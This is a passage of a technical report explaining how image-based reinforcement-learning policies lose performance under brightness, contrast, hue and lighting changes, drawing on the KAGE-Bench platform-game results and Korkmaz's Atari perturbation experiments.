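# Overfitting of image-based reinforcement-learning policies to luminance and contrast

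## What does an image-based policy see, and what do luminance and contrast mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. An image-based policy chooses actions based on pictures from a camera or simulator, and is also called a visuomotor policy when the actions are movements or control commands.

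An image-based policy that does well on its training images may fail when the same scene is brighter, darker or has a different contrast, even though the task has not changed. This well-known weakness is called overfitting to luminance and contrast. "Overfitting", "luminance" and "contrast" each have several meanings in the literature, so the terms need some care.

### From image to action

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that changes one visual factor at a time, describes the learning loop in a way that isolates the role of the image. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, and a renderer turns that state into an image *o*. The policy receives only *o* and picks an action *a*. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a next state, both of which depend only on *s* and *a*, and the loop repeats.

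The test environment is a flat platform game in which a character runs and jumps to the right. Each image has 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the policy receives 49,152 whole numbers between 0 and 255. It chooses among eight actions, the combinations of left, right and jump. By default the character earns 0.2 for each unit of new ground and loses 10 for a jump, 5 for a step without horizontal movement and 0.1 for every step. None of these rewards and penalties depends on how the game looks. The return is their sum over an episode, with later ones counting slightly less.

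A convolutional neural network processes the pixels. It slides filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Cherepanov and colleagues use a small standard design. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that work on the first layer's output, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3. A layer of 512 units then combines everything and feeds two outputs. One gives the probabilities of the eight actions, and the other estimates how much reward is still to come.

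Before any of this, the program divides every pixel value by 255, which puts the values between 0 and 1. Because the divisor is the same for every picture, a bright picture stays brighter than a dark one, and the network must learn any tolerance to brightness.

Learning means changing the policy's weights, and three families of methods are common in this field. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) lets the current policy act for a while, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while capping the gain from any single update. Q-learning estimates the total future reward each available action would bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Imitation learning trains the policy without rewards to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, often by a human operator. The platform-game benchmark mainly uses PPO.

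### Luminance

In physics, luminance is the luminous intensity that a surface sends in a given direction, divided by the area of the surface as it appears from that direction. This definition comes from CIE's *luminance* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Commission on Illumination. A light meter can measure luminance in candelas per square metre, and it goes up when someone switches on a second lamp.

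Web designers work with a scaled version. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, from the web's main standards body, runs from 0 for the darkest black to 1 for the lightest white. For a colour with red, green and blue parts *R*, *G* and *B*, the formula is

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Green counts most and blue least. Image files store light on a curved scale that uses more of the available numbers for dark tones, where people notice small differences. The formula first undoes that curve, so *R*, *G* and *B* here are linear light intensities rather than stored pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a stored grey value of 0.5 has a relative luminance of about 0.21.

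Reinforcement-learning studies use the term "luminance" more loosely. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, trained 247 simulated users, agents that operate an interface through a model of the human arm. They use "luminance" for the grey level at which the renderer draws something in a 120 by 80 greyscale image, where 0 is black and 1 is white. This is the right choice for their purpose, because the network receives only pixel values. A step from 0.25 to 0.5 in such a study is therefore a change in pixel value, not a doubling of the illumination in a room.

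### Contrast, in two senses

Contrast can be a relation between two parts of a picture. The simplest measure is the difference between their luminances, but other measures give different results. *Attention modulates the effects of stimulus brightness and contrast on time perception* (Karsilar, van Rijn and Mathôt, 2026), a psychology experiment with human viewers, provides an example with luminances measured on the screen. The background was 60.53 candelas per square metre, the brightest patch 109.50 and the darkest 33.38.

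The bright patch stands out much more by plain difference in luminance, at 49 units against 27 for the dark patch. Weber contrast divides the difference by the background luminance, which gives 0.81 for the bright patch and −0.45 for the dark one. Michelson contrast instead divides the difference by the sum of the two luminances, which makes the contrasts equal in size, at 0.29 and −0.29.

The same thing happens with grey levels. An object at 0.2 on a background of 0.1 and an object at 0.9 on a background of 0.8 both differ from their surroundings by 0.1, but the Michelson contrast is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The plain difference is the most natural measure when a network's input is the grey level itself. Its sign also gives the luminance ordering of the two regions (which one is brighter), which "high contrast" alone does not specify.

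The root-mean-square contrast of a whole image is the standard deviation of all its pixel values after they are scaled to between 0 and 1. This single number describes how widely the grey levels spread, but it doesn't identify the objects in the image. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* applies this measure to natural scenes.

Contrast can also mean a setting, like the slider in a photo editor, that scales all the differences between pixel values in an image by the same factor. In a robustness test, "contrast 2" means that this factor is 2.

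### The brightness and contrast formula

Most brightness and contrast changes in these experiments are versions of one line of arithmetic. The tutorial OpenCV's *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, from the makers of a widely used image-processing library, gives it in code. With pixel values between 0 and 1 it reads

o′ = clip(α o + β)

Here *o* is the old pixel value and *o′* is the new one. The positive factor α sets the contrast, and the constant β sets the brightness. "Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1, because the image format can't store values outside that range.

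Adding 0.3 to the brightness of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and clipping reduces the last value to 1.0. The first three pixels are still 0.2 apart, but the last two are now only 0.1 apart. A fifth pixel at 0.7 would also become 1.0, making it indistinguishable from the pixel that started at 0.8, and subtracting 0.3 would not restore the difference. A pure brightness change therefore also lowers the contrast once it clips. In this example, the root-mean-square contrast of the four pixels drops from 0.22 to 0.19.

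Doubling the contrast requires choosing which grey level stays fixed. Stretching around a midpoint *m* gives α(o − m) + m, which is the same formula with β = (1 − α)m. With α = 2 and *m* = 0.5, β is −0.5 and the four pixels become −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, which clip to 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 0, they become 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1 after clipping, a much brighter picture. Two papers that both "double the contrast" may therefore have changed their images differently. OpenCV points out the same difference between its own formula and the contrast tool in the photo editor GIMP, which seems to stretch around the centre.

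Cherepanov and colleagues stretch colour values around mid-grey, 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, and allow factors as high as 128. At that factor, the formula changes a colour value of 129 to 255 and a value of 127 to 0. Each colour channel then contains almost only 0s and 255s, so this setting is closer to a threshold than to an ordinary increase in contrast.

It is worth seeing what the formula does to the first layer of a network. Suppose a filter has weights *w* and constant *b*, and its sum over a patch of the original image is Σwo + b. After the change, and before any clipping, the sum is

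α Σwo + β Σw + b

The brightness term β drops out of a filter's response only if the filter's weights add up to zero, as they do in a filter that subtracts one side of an edge from the other. If a filter averages its patch, its response shifts by the full β. The contrast factor α multiplies both filters' responses. Nothing in an ordinary convolutional network's design forces a filter's weights to add up to zero.

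The remaining setting, gamma, applies a power law, o′ = o^γ, to values between 0 and 1. With γ = 2, the four pixels become 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, so they are all darker, with the dark tones closer together and the bright ones further apart. With γ = 0.5, the picture becomes brighter. Black and white are unchanged in both cases, and no values need clipping. The curve used to store image files is also approximately a gamma curve, which is why it shares the name. The platform-game benchmark offers exponents from 0.5 to 2.

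### Three changes that people confuse

"The policy fails when the brightness changes" can describe three quite different situations.

A filter over the whole image applies the same rule to every pixel after rendering. Course notes from MIT's computer-science laboratory, CSAIL, call brightness, contrast and gamma point operations because each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same spot, so the filter doesn't move anything in the image. With a positive α, or with gamma, clipping can make a darker region equal to a brighter one, but the darker region can never become the brighter of the two.

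A luminance change can also affect only one element, such as the target, the background or a distractor (a visible object with no bearing on success), and leave the rest of the image as it was. Selder and colleagues vary the grey levels of the background, task-relevant objects and distractors separately. Most pixels may be the same as in training, but the changed element's luminance relative to the others is different, and a target that used to be darker than its background can now be lighter.

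When scene lighting changes, the light varies from place to place. A lamp brightens what is near it, casts shadows that add edges to the image, and puts highlights on shiny surfaces. A grey cup has a lower pixel value in the shade than on the lit side of the table. If the four pixels stand for four surfaces and a shadow halves the light on the last two, they become 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The third surface is now darker than the second, and the fourth has the same value as the second although their materials are different.

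| Change | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 becomes | Can it reverse which region is brighter? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image filter, brightness +0.3 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | No |
| Whole-image filter, contrast doubled around 0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | No |
| One element redrawn at 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 | Yes |
| Shadow over the last two, light halved | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | Yes |

Published categories do not always match these distinctions. Cherepanov and colleagues separate "filters" from "effects", and include point lights with adjustable intensity, radius and falloff among the effects. But the filters include a vignette, which darkens the edges of the picture, and a radial light, which brightens its centre. Both depend on position, so they behave more like lighting than like a brightness slider. An average over the filters therefore mixes uniform and position-dependent brightness changes, along with hue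 changes and added noise. The lights are also stylised overlays on a flat game, very different from the light of a window and a lamp in a real workshop.

### What overfitting means when the task stays the same

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones because it has learned details peculiar to the training set. In a game, the new examples might be levels with gaps in different places. This report covers a narrower kind of overfitting, in which the levels, physics and rewards stay the same and only the rendering changes. Selder and colleagues describe agents that overfit to "rendering artifacts", such as whether the background is black or grey.

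The usual measure is the generalisation gap. If J(π) stands for the average return of a policy π, then

Δ(π) = J(π; training appearance) − J(π; changed appearance)

Researchers compute the same gap for the success rate, the share of trials in which the agent completes the task. Cherepanov and colleagues express it as a percentage of the training success rate, so a policy that succeeds in 90% of trials under the training appearance and 30% under a new one has a gap of 67%. They warn that a policy that fails under both appearances also has a small gap without being robust, so the gap is meaningful only alongside the training score.

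They support the measure with a short theorem about policies that use only the current image. For a fixed appearance, averaging the policy's action probabilities in each state over the images the renderer might draw gives a rule that maps states directly to actions. This rule has exactly the same expected return as the original policy under that appearance. Changing the appearance is therefore equivalent to replacing one such rule with another while the game stays the same. For example, a policy might jump at the foot of a step with probability 0.95 under the training colours and 0.40 under brighter ones. The step is the same height in both cases, but under the brighter colours the agent is in effect following a worse rule.

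By the theorem, the gap comes from the images and the policy's response to them, but the policy may not be at fault. If a brightness filter clips the target and the background to the same white, the target is no longer visible, and no policy that depends on seeing it could do well, however broadly it was trained. The policy has overfitted only if the changed image still contains the information the task requires. One way to check is to train a new policy on the changed images from the start. If it succeeds, the information was there, and the first policy relied on grey levels that were irrelevant to the task.

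## How much performance is lost when only brightness, contrast or lighting changes?

The platform-game benchmark provides the most direct evidence because each test changes one part of the game's appearance without changing the game itself. Cherepanov and colleagues trained policies that completed the level in 90% of episodes, but in only 4% with the brightness filter at its maximum. A contrast filter with a factor of 128 reduced the completion rate from 94% to 8%, and a point light reduced it from 77% to 22%.

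Most of the settings behind these numbers are extreme, and the benchmark's definition of completing the level allows almost no error.

### What a new renderer can influence

The argument that the images cause the performance loss relies on the theorem that changing the appearance is equivalent to replacing one mapping from states to actions with another. The short proof shows which assumptions matter.

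Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, r(s, a) the reward, and π(a | o) the probability that the policy picks action *a* on receiving image *o*. The renderer draws image *o* in state *s* with probability O_ξ(o | s), where ξ is a complete set of appearance settings. Of these four functions, only O_ξ depends on ξ.

The image affects nothing but the choice of action, so it can be averaged out:

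π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s), summed over all images *o*

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy. Suppose a noisy renderer draws a state as image A 70% of the time and as image B 30% of the time. If the policy jumps with probability 0.9 on image A and 0.2 on image B, the induced probability of jumping in that state is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Now compare the original agent with an imaginary one that knows the state directly and follows π_ξ. Both start in the same way, choose each action with the same probability in each state, and face the same physics. Every sequence of states and actions is therefore equally likely for both, and so

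J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M)

where M_ξ is the game as drawn with settings ξ and M is the same game without pictures. The gap between two appearances is then exactly the difference in return between two induced policies in one unchanged game. Because entire sequences match, the result also covers distance travelled, success and anything else that depends only on states and actions.

The averaging step works only for a memoryless policy, one whose action depends on the current image alone. If a policy also uses earlier frames, whether it jumps in a given state might depend on what was on screen ten frames ago, so no single probability per state can reproduce its behaviour. A new renderer would still affect such a policy only through the images, but the compact formula would no longer apply. The benchmark's policies are memoryless because they receive only the current frame, though a single frame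 doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling.

If the game picks a background colour at the start of an episode and keeps it, the theorem applies to each colour separately, and the returns must be averaged afterwards. Suppose a policy plays perfectly on black and never jumps on purple. If the two colours are equally common, it succeeds in half of its episodes. Averaging its action probabilities across colours first would describe a different agent, one that is half as likely to jump at each step as the original policy is on black, whatever the colour. The benchmark correctly averages returns when it defines performance over several appearances.

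The theorem doesn't predict the size of a loss, which only testing can show.

### The test procedure

The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test appearances. Nine pairs add a filter, three add lighting effects, ten change the background, six add distractors, five change the character's appearance and one changes the colour of the platforms.

For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten policies from different random starting points, using PPO and the small convolutional network described earlier. Each run lasted 25 million game steps. Every 300 PPO updates, they tested the policy on 128 episodes with the training appearance and 128 with the test appearance. One update uses 16,384 steps, so each run had about five evaluations. They took the best value of each metric from each run and averaged these over the ten runs. The whole experiment took about 500 GPU-hours.

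An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the character ends at least 490 units from its starting point. At the default speed of one unit per step, a perfect run covers about 500 units, so the character can lose only about ten steps and still succeed.

### Results for filters and lights

The table gives average success rates and the reductions in return and distance travelled. In every row, training used no filter or light.

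| Test appearance | Success in training | Success in test | Distance lost | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 20% | 507 |
| Contrast 128 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 18% | 524 |
| Saturation 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 13% | 593 |
| Hue rotated by 180° | 0.86 | 0.01 | 24% | 728 |
| Point light, intensity 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 15% | 385 |
| Four point lights | 0.89 | 0.04 | 26% | 639 |
| Vignette, strength 10 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 2% | 526 |
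| Pixelation, factor 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 7% | 167 |

Chance variation between runs can't explain drops of this size. The standard error of the test score is 0.01 for both brightness and contrast, and 0.04 for the single point light.

Some training scores are below 1 apparently because some runs never learned the game, while the rest learned it almost perfectly. In the brightness row, the training success is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The distance and return are also consistent with one run getting stuck about 80 units from the start. Leaving out the failed run would raise the test score at brightness 1 to at most about 0.05.

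### Could any policy have coped with these images?

Training new policies directly on the filtered images would settle this, but Cherepanov and colleagues report no such runs. Each filter has to be judged separately.

Brightness is the hardest case to judge. The setting runs from −1 to 1, and the configuration file describes it as an additive change "scaled in code" but doesn't give the scale. If 1 meant adding the full range of pixel values, every pixel would clip to white and the screen would be blank. If it meant adding half that range, the brighter half of the scale would turn white, but darker parts would remain distinct. The results don't rule out a blank screen. With a blank screen, a policy would pick from the same action probabilities at every step, and its character could easily cover a good distance but rarely finish in time. The 0.04 figure is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

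The details hidden by a contrast factor of 128 depend on the colours. Two light greys would both become white, but a pure cyan platform on a black background would not change, because the channels of both colours are already at 0 or 255.

The saturation filter brightens coloured areas as well as removing their colour. It works in HSV, a colour scheme where a colour's "value" is the largest of its red, green and blue parts. Setting the saturation to 0 raises the other two parts to match the largest. Pure red, pure cyan and white all turn white, so some boundaries can vanish. The relative luminance of pure red rises from 0.21 to 1, and that of pure cyan from 0.79 to 1. The performance drop from 1.00 to 0.02 therefore reflects a change in both colour and luminance.

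Rotating the hue gives much better evidence of overfitting. A 180° rotation swaps red with cyan and blue with yellow, and leaves black, white and grey unchanged. It loses no information about the scene, because a second rotation restores the original picture, apart from rounding. A policy that first undid the rotation and then acted as before would therefore score as well as it did in training. The trained policies instead fell from 0.86 to 0.01, which is overfitting by any definition.

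Hue rotation also changes luminance. Pure cyan drops from 0.79 to 0.21 when it becomes red. The filter can also reverse the luminance order of two colours, which uniform brightness and contrast filters can't do. Pure blue is darker than pure red, but the filter turns blue into yellow and red into cyan, and yellow is brighter than cyan. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new colours from that of their new relative brightness.

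Pixelation, by comparison, destroys detail but roughly preserves the colour of each area, and it reduced success by only about a third, from 0.67 to 0.44. These policies were far more sensitive to a reversible change of colour than to a loss of fine detail.

The severity of the settings also varies. Brightness 1, saturation 0 and a hue rotation of 180° all lie at the ends of their ranges. The vignette is more extreme, with a strength of 10 when the expected range, according to the configuration file, is roughly 0 to 1. The single point light is milder. Its intensity of 0.5 is half the default, on a scale from 0.1 to 5, but it still cut success by 71%.

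This test is therefore the closest to an ordinary lighting change, although training included no light. None of the 34 pairs darkens the image uniformly or uses the gamma filter, so the benchmark has no figures for the performance lost under either change.

### Distance, success and return give different answers

At brightness 1, success fell by 96% but distance by only 20%. The strict success threshold of 490 explains much of this difference. The average distance dropped from 457 units to 364, so the characters still progressed through the level but lost far more than the ten steps the threshold allowed. Cherepanov and colleagues chose 490 because it represents a near-complete run, and they write that they did not tune it to exaggerate the gaps. A threshold of 400 would presumably have produced a smaller loss from the same runs, particularly with the vignette, where the average distance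 under the filter was 407.

The return helps show what went wrong during a run. The published returns appear to be undiscounted sums, since holding the jump button for all 500 steps gives −5,000.3, almost exactly 500 penalties of 10. A good run scores about −9. It earns roughly 100 for covering 500 units and loses 50 over the 500 steps, so penalties account for the other 59 points, or about six jumps.

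On this basis, most of the return lost at brightness 1 comes from standing still. The characters covered 93 fewer units. If each missing unit was a time step without movement, it cost 5 points in penalty and 0.2 in lost progress, which adds up to about 483 of the 507 points lost. The character probably runs into a step in the level, fails to jump and stays there for a while.

The vignette seems to have caused a different failure. Distance fell by only 9 units, which accounts for less than 50 of the 526 points lost. The rest would correspond to about 48 extra jump-button presses per episode. This estimate is rough because the best distance and the best return in a run can come from different evaluations. Still, the agent apparently mostly stalled under the other filter and mostly jumped for no reason under the vignette, although the two filters reduced return by nearly the same amount.

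Return alone can also hide how often the agent finishes. Replacing a skeleton character with a clown lowered return by 129 points and success from 0.60 to 0.55. Adding indigo distractor circles to a game whose character is a teal circle lowered return slightly less, by 116 points, but reduced success from 0.99 to 0.57. Ranking the two changes by return would therefore put them in the wrong order. Cherepanov and colleagues warn in their plain-language summary that an agent can look fine by a common measure and never finish the level.

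A loss of return also has no natural percentage, because a perfect score here is slightly negative and dividing by the training return would give enormous, meaningless numbers. For this or a similar reason, the benchmark reports an absolute difference for return and percentages for distance and success. It also reports "progress", which is the distance divided by 490 and so adds no independent information.

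Average distance can also mislead, because it can rise while policies get worse at the task. With random colour jitter, which changes from step to step, the average distance was 3% higher than in training, although success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The training average probably includes two failed runs in which the character hardly moved. Random colour changes may have raised the average by getting the character moving in one or both of those runs, even as they disrupted the good runs.

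### A player that ignores the screen

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested a rule that presses right and jump at every step, whatever the screen shows. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, while a policy that chose its actions at random never succeeded.

This means that success rate and return have to be read together. In the test that brightens the centre of the picture with a radial light, the trained policies averaged a success rate of only 0.60 under their own training appearance, barely above the blind rule. However, their return was −581, against −5,000 for the blind rule, which shows that they had learned to finish without constant jumping. Return alone would be just as misleading in the opposite direction, because it places the blind rule below the random policy, which scored −3,892.

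The blind rule of ignoring the picture and holding two buttons would have worked far better than the trained policies at brightness 1, which finished 4% of the time. It would also have beaten a policy trained on images with randomly coloured patches, which reached 16% on the same test.

A penalty on jumping may explain why a trained policy does so much worse than one that ignores the image. Each jump loses the agent 10 points, so it learns to jump only about six times and run the rest of the time. When a changed image no longer triggers a jump, the character keeps running and gets stuck. Without the penalty, policies might learn to jump constantly, and a brightness filter could then do much less damage. The performance loss therefore depends on both this game's penalties and the network's response to brightness.

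### The training background matters more than the test background

The background tests come closest to the missing control because several of them use the same test images and differ only in how the policy was trained.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
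| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One picture | Another picture | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Policies trained on black backgrounds lost 92% of their success on purple ones and 99% on a mixture of purple, lime and indigo. Policies trained on red, green and blue lost only 19% on the same mixture, so the game was clearly still playable with the new backgrounds. The black-trained policies therefore failed because of what they had learned, not because of clipping or hidden platforms.

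On purple, the average distance also fell from 453 units to 183, a much bigger drop than at brightness 1. Many of these characters got stuck long before the finishing line.

The number of training backgrounds can't fully explain how well a policy copes with a new one, because policies trained with a single picture lost only 10% when the picture changed. A detailed picture contains many colours and grey levels and scrolls as the character moves, so the network receives a variety of surroundings even from one image. Plain black provides no such variety, and its pixels have the value 0, so they add nothing to a filter's sum, whereas purple pixels do. This may be why black is such a poor training background, although the benchmark doesn't test the explanation.

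The pattern held when the character was an animated skeleton. Success fell from 0.95 to 0.01 between black and purple, but rose from 0.97 to 0.98 when policies trained on three pictures were tested on a new one. As with the hue filter, purple differs from black in both colour and luminance, so these tests can't separate their effects.

Cherepanov and colleagues also trained policies on black backgrounds and tested them on a growing set of colours, adding white first, then red, green and blue. Success declined at each stage. In their January 2026 version, they described this as "a clear dose-response trend", as if the background were becoming progressively harder. They corrected this reading in the later conference version. Each episode has one background colour, so adding colours simply makes black less common. A policy that always succeeded on black and always failed on other colours would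 score 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. This effect could by itself produce the decline, even if no colour were harder than the last.

### How choosing the best scores and the test pairs affects the results

Taking the best of about five evaluations in each run inflates the test scores. Someone deploying a policy would not know which version works best under the new lighting, and would usually pick one by its training score. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the best value deliberately, to find out how much transfer is achievable at any point in training.

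Choosing the best evaluation probably makes the losses look too small here. Successful runs already score close to 1 under the training appearance, so the choice can hardly raise that score, whereas a lucky checkpoint can substantially raise a test score that starts near 0. A typical checkpoint would then have a test score below the reported 0.04 at brightness 1 or 0.08 at contrast 128.

The same procedure makes the scores less directly comparable with the theorem, which compares one fixed policy under two appearances. The best training score and the best test score can come from different stages of training, and therefore from different policies. This hardly matters when success drops from 0.90 to 0.04. It is a good reason not to interpret the sign of small differences, such as the apparent improvement from 0.77 to 0.78 with three pictures.

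The average losses depend on which test pairs were chosen. Cherepanov and colleagues tried many settings on the same kind of PPO policy, then selected 34 pairs that covered both severe and mild failures. This selection can't account for a drop from 0.90 to 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01, so the individual results stand, but it does affect any average over them. The average loss is 87% for the nine filter tests, 81% for the three lighting tests, 53% for the background tests, 31% for the distractor tests and 21% for the character-appearance tests. Adding a few gentle filters would lower the filter average, and removing the easy backgrounds would raise the background average.

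The average background loss of 53% is particularly uninformative because no pair is close to it. Five of the ten pairs start from black and lose between 92% and 99%, while the other five range from a loss of 19% to a gain of about 1%. The ranking of filters above backgrounds therefore doesn't show that brightness is generally more harmful than a new background. Changing the background from black to purple reduced success nearly as much as maximum brightness did, and reduced distance much more.

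Cherepanov and colleagues accept this limit and describe the ranking as a property of their benchmark and this family of policies. The game is flat, the changes are stylised and the policy is a small network, so the 96% loss at brightness 1 doesn't predict how a robot would perform in a brighter room. The hue and background results give much stronger support to a narrower conclusion, that a policy can play almost perfectly under its training appearance and fail almost completely on images that still contain all the information needed to play.

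## How small a change is enough to break a policy?

In one experiment, an agent playing the Atari game JamesBond lost 91% of its score after a brightness and contrast change that altered no pixel by more than about 8% of the available range. This change is far milder than the extreme filter settings in the platform-game benchmark.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, ran this test on five games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. The agents had learned by double Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that picks the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another, which reduces overestimates. During play, Korkmaz replaced every frame *s* with

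ŝ = α s + β

before the agent received it. As before, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Both stayed fixed for a given game, and the game itself did not change.

### Measuring the damage and the visible difference

Atari games score on very different scales, so Korkmaz converts each loss into a normalised impact:

I = (Score_clean − Score_changed) / (Score_clean − Score_min)

Score_clean is the agent's score on unaltered frames, Score_changed is its score on altered frames, and Score_min is a fixed minimum for the game. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the minimum. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from 21 to 0 has an impact of 21/42, or 0.5. Dividing the loss by the clean score would give 1, even though the agent would still be winning about as many points as its opponent.

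To measure how different the frames look, Korkmaz uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that approximates human judgement. A program feeds both frames through a network trained to recognise images and records the activations, which are the outputs of the network's filters, at several layers. It rescales the activations at each position to a common length, weights them, and takes the squared difference between the two frames. It then averages over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers:

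d(s, ŝ) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (y_{l,hw}(s) − y_{l,hw}(ŝ)) ‖²

Here *y* stands for the rescaled activations, *w_l* for the weights of layer *l*, *H_l* and *W_l* for the layer's height and width, and ⊙ for channel-by-channel multiplication. Identical frames have a distance of 0. There is no fixed distance at which people start to notice a difference, so the measure is most useful for comparing changes to the same game.

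### Results in five games

The table gives averages over ten runs. The last two columns are for perturbations that an algorithm optimised for each frame.

| Game | α | β | Impact | LPIPS | Impact, optimised | LPIPS, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamesBond | 0.9 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.45 | 0.262 |
| BankHeist | 1.2 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.031 | 0.98 | 0.066 |
| Pong | 1.7 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.219 | 1.00 | 0.613 |
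| Riverraid | 2.4 | −275 | 0.95 | 0.215 | 0.93 | 0.271 |
| TimePilot | 2.4 | −260 | 0.66 | 0.105 | 0.57 | 0.134 |

Korkmaz does not state the pixel scale or what happens to values outside it. The scale is almost certainly 0 to 255, because adding 20 on a scale from 0 to 1 would change the image far too much for an LPIPS distance of 0.011.

JamesBond provides the best evidence that a small change can be enough to break a policy. Black goes from 0 to 20, a grey of 100 becomes 110, 200 stays at 200, and white drops from 255 to 249.5. No value leaves the range, so nothing is clipped, and every brighter region stays at least as bright as its darker neighbours. The score still fell to 45 from about 520, a baseline inferred from the published impact.

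The other settings change the image more than their offsets suggest, because α also changes the brightness. In Pong, a grey of 100 becomes 210. Clipping would turn everything above 126 white in Pong and everything above 179 white in BankHeist. Korkmaz describes the changes as visually imperceptible, which is plausible for JamesBond but hard to believe for Pong.

The large negative offsets in Riverraid and TimePilot mostly compensate for the high contrast factor. The Riverraid setting is equivalent to stretching the contrast around a grey of about 196, since (1 − 2.4) × 196 is roughly −275. Every value below 115 then becomes negative. If the program clipped these values to 0, they would all become black and objects could disappear. If it took absolute values, black would become white. If it passed the negative numbers on, no information would be lost, but the network would receive inputs unlike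 any it had seen in training. These two games are therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares four of Korkmaz's changes in the game Freeway. By SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, the brightness and contrast change was the mildest, at 0.94 out of 1, against 0.60 for blurring. But a network trained to reproduce ordinary Freeway frames reproduced the brighter frames much less accurately than the blurred ones, with an error of 15.3 against 5.8, so a frame can look almost the same to a person and still be very unusual compared with the training images.

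### Comparison with optimised perturbations

The optimised perturbations come from the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest pixel change that makes the agent choose a different action. This method needs access to the agent's network and a new calculation for every frame, whereas the brightness change applies the same formula to all frames.

Brightness and contrast changes did more damage than the optimised perturbations in four of the five games, and had a smaller LPIPS distance in all five. But the only large difference in damage was in JamesBond, where the agent scored 45 with the brightness change and 285 with the optimised perturbations. The tiny difference in BankHeist is not meaningful, because Korkmaz lists the same score of 17 there for brightness and for image-compression artifacts, but gives an impact of 0.966 for brightness and 0.980 for the artifacts.

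The comparison also favours brightness to some extent. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises pixel distance, so there is no reason to expect it to do well on LPIPS. It also doesn't try to lower the agent's score. Korkmaz (2022) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* that a perturbation that changes the agent's action is not necessarily bad for the agent. The results still show that a crude change to the whole image can be as harmful as a calculated one.

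Changing brightness and contrast also seems to change which parts of the image matter to the agent. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated which pixel changes would most quickly weaken the agent's preference for its chosen action, and extracted the dominant pattern over ten episodes. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the pattern from one set of episodes matches the sensitivities in another. In BankHeist, two unaltered sets scored 0.84, but the score dropped to 0.31 when one set had altered brightness and contrast. In Pong, it dropped from 0.49 to 0.17. Part of this drop may occur because an agent that plays badly reaches different situations and so sees different frames.

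### Why training against tiny changes may not help

Adversarial training tries to protect an agent by preparing it for worst-case pixel changes. Korkmaz tested two such methods. The first, SA-DDQN (State-Adversarial Double Deep Q-Network), considers every version ŝ of a training frame in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small limit. It then adds a penalty to the training objective:

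max( max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c )

Q is the estimated future reward, a\* is the action the agent prefers on the original frame, and the inner maximum runs over all allowed frames ŝ and all other actions *a*. The penalty is positive if some allowed change would give another action a higher Q than a\*. It decreases as a\*'s lead grows, and stops decreasing once that lead reaches *c*. The second method, RADIAL, calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's estimated value over the allowed frames, and penalises overlaps that could lead to a worse choice.

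These methods fail against brightness changes partly because the changes are too large. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, gives the largest pixel change that SA-DDQN protects against as 1/255, or one grey level. Adding 3 to every pixel exceeds that limit, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

Another explanation involves spatial frequency, which describes how quickly an image changes from one place to the next. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, high frequencies to fine detail, and the zero frequency to the average brightness. If F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency *u* and vertical frequency *v*, then before any clipping

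F_ŝ(0, 0) = α F_s(0, 0) + β

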